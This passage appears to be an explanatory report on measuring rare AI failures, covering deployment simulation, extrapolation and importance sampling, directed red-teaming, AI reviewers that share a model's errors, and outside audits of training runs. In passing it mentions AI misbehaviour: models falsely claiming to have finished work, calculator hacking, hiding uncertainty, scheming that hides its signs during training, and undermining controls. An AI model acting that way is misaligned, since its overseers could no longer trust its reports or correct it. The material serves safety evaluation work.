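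A developer can also avoid some of the error by comparing two simulations. If the simulated rates for the old and new models are both half the real rates, their ratio is still correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's largest model. It predicts that sexual content will rise by 40% and harmful mental health responses will fall by about 40%, with no other significant changes. The test used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

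In the same document, OpenAI puts the median error from its simulation at a factor of 1.2. It measured this by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, so the figure leaves out any error from changes in what users ask. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also relies on a comparison, reporting that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

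### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a behaviour less often, they were right 63.9% of the time.

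*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the WildChat test in more detail and adds two older models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the test at a rate similar to its real one, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour. The old conversations were much less useful for predicting behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Raw errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for others. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all kinds of misalignment was a factor of 3.6.

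Many of the graders also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for hiding uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor could use public conversations to roughly estimate which ordinary chat failures are common, but would need newer data to do the same for AI agents.

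### What a clean test rules out

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

If a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* shows how common they could still be. A failure with rate $p$ stays out of $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

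$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is still possible, since a model with that rate would pass the test 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per billion replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
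| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |

To rule out a rate of one in ten million with the same confidence, a developer would need 30 million clean replies.

The rule of three assumes that the test messages resemble real ones and that the grader catches every failure. A search for unknown behaviours needs more examples, because an auditor may overlook something that happens only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new behaviour once it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. Under these assumptions, with 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only rates above 2.9 per 100,000, compared with about 0.4 under the rule of three.

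### Sampling a predicted weak point more heavily

A developer who knows where a failure is likely can sample those cases more heavily, then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of *stratified sampling* for future simulations.

Suppose a failure happens mainly in conversations about tax, which make up 1% of use. The developer samples 100,000 replies about tax and finds 20 failures, a rate of 1 in 5,000. These failures then occur in 2 of every million replies overall. The developer would have had to sample ten million replies at random to find as many.

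The developer still has to sample the other 99% of conversations. If 100,000 replies from those conversations contain no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as 30 per million, by the rule of three. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 32 per million, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the conversations where nobody expected a problem. Stratified sampling measures the failure rate at a predicted weak point precisely, but it can't show that the prediction covered most of the failures.

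### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models generate text partly at random, so a query that gets a safe reply today might get a harmful one tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to get evidence from tests in which nothing went wrong. It measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, but the model is closer to failing on it than on a query with a probability of one in a billion.

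The method uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, and convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises.

2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.

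3. Fit a straight line to these ten points:

$$\log S = a\psi + b$$

4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected after release. This gives the score that about one query in $n$ will exceed:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

To convert this back into a probability, calculate $e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1%, the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.1%, and the scores of the ten riskiest lie exactly on a line. The two probabilities convert to scores of −1.53 and −1.93, and the line through them has $a = -5.68$ and $b = -15.58$. For 100,000 queries, $\log n$ is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.72, or a probability of 12.9%.

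| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 25.6% |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by 1.5, taking it from 4.61 to 3.07 to 2.05 and so on.

The developer can also use the line to estimate how common very risky queries are. Here the forecast reaches 50% at about 47 million queries, so about one query in 47 million would produce the behaviour at least half the time.

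Many low probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one failure among $n$ queries, with one reply to each, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is 63%, even though no single query is risky.

### How well the extrapolation works

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

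Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But some missed by far more, and the average error on the logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores was worse, with an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

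To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked whether they contained a key term. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed 50%.

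The method also worked on less hostile use. A language model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling a model to be a health assistant, and the researchers measured how likely each set was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. A model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

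In all these tests, the queries used to make the forecast and the later ones came from the same source. After release, users change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model learn from failed attempts. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested, whereas a large service might receive a million times the number tested.

### Why the line can miss

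Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identified the sources of this method's errors in their ICML paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. They found that the method usually overestimates risk, even if the highest scores follow exactly the pattern it assumes.

Part of the reason is that the method assigns the highest scores shares that are too close together on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the scores are scaled so that the true line has a slope of −1. The highest score in a sample is then 1 unit above the second highest on average. But the method assigns them shares of 1/1,000 and 2/1,000, whose logarithms differ by only 0.69. On the fitted line, scores therefore tend to rise too quickly as the number of queries grows. With ten scores, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method was biased towards overestimating risk for deployments up to 10,000 times the size of the test. This fits Jones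 and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low.

The forecast can also be much too low if the test misses a rare kind of failure. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line fitted to the top ten scores describes only ordinary queries. A deployment with 100,000 queries would contain about ten that use the trick, and the forecast would leave out the failures they cause. An evaluator who suspects such a trick from the training data therefore has to test for it separately.

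The highest scores also may not follow a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures on real WildChat conversations, including a toxicity score and reply length. The shape differed greatly across measures and sample sizes, so no single correction would work for all.

Researchers have proposed training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, the developer repeatedly makes a forecast from a small set of tasks, compares it with the results on a larger set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. At first this often made models more predictable by making them riskier, so the researchers blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task. The forecasts then improved in two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and one with an agent crossing a grid with hazards. Nobody has shown that this works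 for a large model with many kinds of failure.

### Making rare failures common and correcting for it

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a very small one directly can take tens of thousands of replies. Checking only one reply per query can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

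They reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. The evaluator makes an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, much like a persona vector. This version gives harmful answers far more often. The evaluator samples answers $x_i$ from it and gives each one a weight, to correct for how much likelier the unsafe version was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

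Here $p_{\text{target}}$ and $q_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to an answer, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

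On five open models, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get close to the same results. The estimates also showed that a developer who measures the risk of only one wording of a request learns very little about the risk of the request overall. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request in 25 ways that weren't meant to get around safety training. Phi-4, one of the five models, had about a one in a million chance of complying with a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of complying with the most effective rewording.

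The researchers then used the risks of some queries to forecast the highest risk among others. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries have a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of test queries have a risk above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will also have a risk above 10%. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers split the reworded queries at random, so versions of the same request appeared in both the test set and the new set. Entirely new requests would be harder to forecast.

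Importance sampling can fail in much the same way as extrapolation. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version hardly ever writes, the sample will probably contain no such answers and the estimate will be too low. The lowest published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, are also far below what the researchers could check with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

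*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts with random prompts and keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, such as the worst tenth. It then makes small changes to these prompts, keeps only the new ones that produce behaviour at least as bad as the cut-off, and repeats this with a stricter cut-off. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each cut-off. If three rounds each keep a tenth, and a fifth of the last group reach the level of bad behaviour being studied, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

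Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 prompts. However, the prompts are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed considerably when the researchers used a different model to build the prompts. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

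## Using predictions to direct red-teaming and human oversight

Before release, *red-teamers* search for inputs that make a model fail. After release, reviewers can check some of the model's answers before anyone acts on them. Neither group can check everything, so a developer who has predicted the model's weak points still has to decide how much time each group should spend on each weak point.

### Ranking slices

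Suppose a company divides the expected uses of its model into three slices and estimates each slice's share of use and failure rate, perhaps through deployment simulation.

| Slice | Uses per 100,000 | Predicted failure rate | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| B | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| C | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Reviewers who check only C see 2% of the uses and can catch 200 of the 370 failures, or 54%. If they also check B, they see 10% of the uses and can catch 76% of the failures. Catching the rest would require checking A, which is nine times as much work as checking B and C together.

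The best slice of inputs to fix may not be the best one to review. Suppose slice A causes 90 failures and slice B causes 80. Halving the failure rate would prevent 45 failures in A but only 40 in B. But a reviewer who checks 1,000 answers will find about ten failures if the answers come from B and only about one if they come from A.

Severity can change the order again. If a failure in B means an irreversible payment and does five times as much harm as a failure in another slice, B causes twice as much total harm as C and becomes the most important slice to fix. Reviewers should still start with C, because an average answer there is ten times as likely to fail as one in B and so carries twice the expected harm.

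Red-teamers should prioritize slices differently from reviewers. Reviewers prevent some harm each time they catch a failure, but once red-teamers have confirmed that the model fails on 10% of the inputs in a slice, they learn little from another example of the same failure. Their time is better spent on slices where the forecast is uncertain and a failure would be serious.

### Keeping a reserve of random checks

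Now suppose the forecast was wrong, and the true failure rates are 0.3% for A and 1% for C. A causes 270 failures, B 80 and C 20. The total is still 370, but reviewers who check only C catch about 5% of them. They also find 20 failures where they expected 200, so the company could easily conclude that the model is much safer than it had feared.

To guard against this, the company can reserve some checks for random uses outside C. Suppose it can check 2,000 of every 100,000 uses, and spends 1,500 checks on C and 500 on a random sample of A and B. If the original forecast was right, reviewers will catch about 151 failures instead of 200, which is a considerable drop, and only about one of the 151 will come from the random checks.

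In return, the company gets information about A and B. Over a million uses, the 5,000 random checks should find about 9 failures if the forecast is right and about 18 if A fails 0.3% of the time. With a correct forecast, the chance of finding 18 or more would be only about 0.4%. After the first 100,000 uses, the expected numbers are 0.9 and 1.8, which are too close to tell apart. If a product has few users, the company needs to check a larger share of uses at random or wait longer for a result.

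Testing effort held back from a directed search can also turn up kinds of failure that the search doesn't look for. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that would make a Qwen model fail on questions it had answered correctly. A score based on earlier failures helped the researchers find more rewordings that caused failures, but it didn't help them find a new type of rewording that did so reliably.

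### Recovering the overall failure rate

The company can't work out its overall failure rate by dividing failures by checks, because it checked C far more heavily than the rest. It has to weight each failure by how likely it was to check that use:

$$\hat F = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model failed on use $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of checking that use. If reviewers check one in 196 uses, each failure they find stands for 196. Every failure then counts once on average, which is why the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. With the true rates above, a million uses would give roughly these results:

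| Slice | Uses | Checks | Failures found | Weight of each | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20,000 | 15,000 | 150 | 1.33 | 200 |
| A and B | 980,000 | 5,000 | 18 | 196 | 3,528 |

The estimate is 3,728 failures per million uses, or 0.37%, and the true number is 3,700. Without the weights, 168 failures in 20,000 checks would give a rate of 0.84%. The weighted estimate is still rough because nearly all of it comes from 18 failures. Chance alone could easily have put it anywhere between about 0.21% and 0.54%.

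Weighting works only if every use has some chance of being checked. If reviewers checked only C, no formula could estimate the failures in A from their results.

### Checking to measure or checking to catch

A company that mainly wants to know its overall failure rate should distribute its checks quite differently. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the most precise estimate comes from giving each slice a number of checks $m_h$ in proportion to its size $N_h$ and to how much the outcomes within it vary:

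$$m_h \;\propto\; N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $p_h$ is the slice's failure rate. With the original forecasts, 67% of the checks should go to A, 19% to B and only 14% to C. The company would then need about half as many checks as with purely random sampling to reach the same precision. But this plan would catch far fewer failures than reviewing C.

*Active testing* applies the same idea when marking answers is expensive. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts which questions will be most informative, and people mark those more often. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate how well versions of Llama 2 classify text. With the same number of marked answers, it reduced the error in those estimates by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate was good enough to guide the testing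 of a model ten times its size.

The method did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the dataset. A more general weakness is that one unexpected failure can dominate the estimate. People rarely grade questions that the surrogate predicts will be easy, so the ones they do grade get very large weights.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted active testing, which uses a surrogate model to choose which questions to mark, to models that write out their answers. The adapted method did no better than random sampling. They had more success when they had the surrogate answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and sampled at random within each group. This limits the weights on the marked answers, because no question is much less likely to be marked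 than the others in its group, however wrong the surrogate is about it. On average, the grouped approach needed 22.9% fewer marked answers than random sampling for the same precision. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

The evidence that directed search finds more failures predates today's language models. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The finished agents failed too rarely for anyone to learn a pattern from their failures, so the researchers used earlier, weaker versions of the same agents:

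1. During training, record each starting situation, such as the shape of the track, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the situation and the stage of training.
3. Draw many new situations at random, and run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Repeat step 3 until the agent fails.

The table shows how many attempts this took, as the median over five agents:

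| Task | Random testing | Directed search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

A simpler search, which reran the situations where the agent had failed during training, was also often much better than random testing. But one of the standing agents had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others. A developer who tests a new language model only on prompts the old one failed on could likewise miss failures on other prompts.

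Uesato and colleagues also used the predictions to estimate failure rates. They sampled situations in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure rate, which for rare failures is nearly the same as Neyman's rule, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They needed 750 driving attempts instead of 11,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

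This works only if the weaker agents' failures are related to those of the final agent. For language models, that is more likely if the weaker version comes from the same pretraining run, since Chang and colleagues found that models from the same run fail on nearly the same prompts.

### Directed search on language models

Few studies have compared directed and undirected testing of language models at equal cost. One of the clearest is by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, who used 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent handling 70 airline customer-service scenarios. They scored each scenario for severity, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. Then they compared rules for choosing which trials to run, with a budget of 50. The score for each rule is the total severity of the failures it found, as a share of the most that anyone could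 have found in 50 trials:

| Rule for choosing the next trial | Score |
|---|---|
| Run every scenario equally often | 24.9% |
| Favour scenarios that have failed most often so far | 66.5% |
| Favour a high failure rate multiplied by severity | 82.1% |
| As above, with predictions for untried scenarios and more flexible exploration | 86.1% |

The predictions used properties known in advance, such as whether the customer had to pay. The same method scored 81.8% without the predictions, so they added only about four percentage points. Most of the gain came from returning to scenarios that had already failed and prioritizing severe ones.

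The score also makes the advantage look larger than a count of failures would. Judging by the published costs, the best rule found about 44 failures in 50 trials, while testing every scenario equally found about 22. Each repeat failure of a scenario also counts as a find, although it may teach the developer nothing new. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, equal testing reached 81.2% and the best rule reached 99.7%.

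At Microsoft, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. A planning model chose what kind of reasoning to test next, such as working out who said something or listing every decision. It was guided by a score for each kind $d$:

$$\text{score}(d) = \hat\mu_d + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k_d}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_d$ is the failure rate so far for questions of kind $d$ (near-failures count half), $N$ is the total number of questions asked, and $k_d$ is the number of kind $d$. After 100 questions, a kind with a 25% failure rate over 40 questions scores 0.59, while a kind with no failures in 4 questions scores 1.07. The formula therefore directs some questions to little-tested kinds, which has a similar purpose to a random reserve.

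The directed search found a failure in 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% for random questions. Both methods used the same number of questions, but the directed search also needed compute for its planning model, so its advantage at equal compute is probably somewhat smaller.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) found a larger difference for models that predict how an environment will change. With 64 tests per run, a directed search reached a preset level of error in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search.

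The evidence is thinner for human review after release. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes directing clinicians' attention to cases where they and a language model are unlikely to make the same mistakes, but it leaves a comparison with uniform review to future work. The 54% in the example above is calculated from a forecast, and no study has yet shown that reviewers achieve such a gain in practice.

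### When an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes

The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. Companies increasingly use a second model for this work, and that model may fail on the same inputs as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept the same false claim:

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

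where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the model accepts 10% of false claims and the reviewer 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the model then accepts 100:

| Correlation between errors | Accepted by both | Share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 78% |
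| 0.36 | 29 | 71% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 50 | 50% |

A reviewer that looks 95% accurate could therefore miss half of the errors it is meant to catch. In one of the researchers' tests on 15 open models, the correlations averaged 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family.

Choosing a reviewer from another family hardly helped in those tests. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly higher across families. A more accurate reviewer can help more. If the reviewer in the table accepted 2% of false claims instead of 5%, about 17 false claims would get past both models at a correlation of 0.36, compared with 22 if the reviewer came from another family instead.

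Two studies from 2025 suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models), against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the other (349 models), against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

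Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the simplest version, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two models with 90% accuracy would have a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 82%. If the observed share is 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also depends on which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability.

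The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because strong judges resemble strong models, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

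An AI model used to search for another model's failures may miss errors that both make. Khairy and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade three OpenAI assistants, including the chat version of GPT-5.2, so the reported failure rates may leave out mistakes that the grader shares. Asking several models to forecast where another will fail may add little to asking one, because they may make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

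A second model can find some defects that the first misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that pairs of AI reviewers reported. Of all the defects a pair reported, 52% were found by both reviewers when they were the same model, compared with 37% to 46% when they were different models.

Human reviewers can miss the model's errors because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. Before relying on any reviewer, human or AI, a company should therefore measure what share of known failures the reviewer catches in the slice it will review. If an AI reviewer catches only half of the failures in C, the plan catches 27% of all failures instead of 54%.

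Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models label both claims true, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models label the false claim true and the true claim false.

### What outsiders can learn about training data

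A good plan depends on good predictions, and many of the methods for making them need training data that most leading developers keep private.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the main types of data and their approximate size, the names of large public datasets, and a description of other sources, including user data and AI-generated text. Developers must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. The law is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, and it takes trade secrets into account.

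The list of the largest domains in such a summary may help an evaluator choose a better stand-in for the training data and check guesses like the one McCoy and colleagues made about the mix of forums and articles in GPT-4's data. The evaluator can't use the summary to calculate a singleton rate or find out that a word like "elucidate" comes mostly from coding examples.

### Assessing training runs from outside

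Much deeper access is the aim of Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July. Apollo tests models for *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. It argues that a model might show signs of this partway through training and later hide them, so tests of the finished model could come too late. It proposes three levels of access:

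| Level | What outsiders would examine |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | The behaviour of versions saved during training |
| Data inspections | Example answers, reinforcement-learning tasks, reward systems and the model's attempts at the tasks |
| Process reviews | A record of what the developer noticed during training and changed in response |

Process reviews matter because a developer who repeatedly trains away reasoning that looks worrying may end up with a model that only seems better. Each change could be reasonable by itself, and nobody would see the overall effect from the data alone.

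Developers' main objection is that outsiders could leak trade secrets. Apollo Research's answer depends on the kind of secret. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so outsiders could work on the developer's computers, with strict limits on how much they can take away. A description of a new algorithm might fit in a sentence, and once someone has read it, only a confidentiality agreement protects it. Apollo therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

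Outsiders could also write instructions for a model to grade the data, send them to the developer, and receive only the scores. Developers could share many of the counts that predict errors in the same way. For example, a developer could run an outsider's program over its training data and return the singleton rate for birthdays or court cases without showing anyone the text.

Developers also worry about delays to releases. Apollo replies that outsiders could do this work during training. It concedes that developers know their systems better than any outsider could, but thinks they have little commercial reason to look for well-hidden scheming. Apollo has an interest here, since it plans to carry out such assessments itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments 2* (2025) that few organisations can do rigorous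 and secure assessments, and that there are no technical standards for evaluating the most advanced models' capabilities.

Outside evaluators have since gained somewhat more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September to giving them access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The study covers models in training, in testing and in use inside the company, but it does not cover ordinary errors such as invented facts.

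How much the evaluators will see is already in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research said in early December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.
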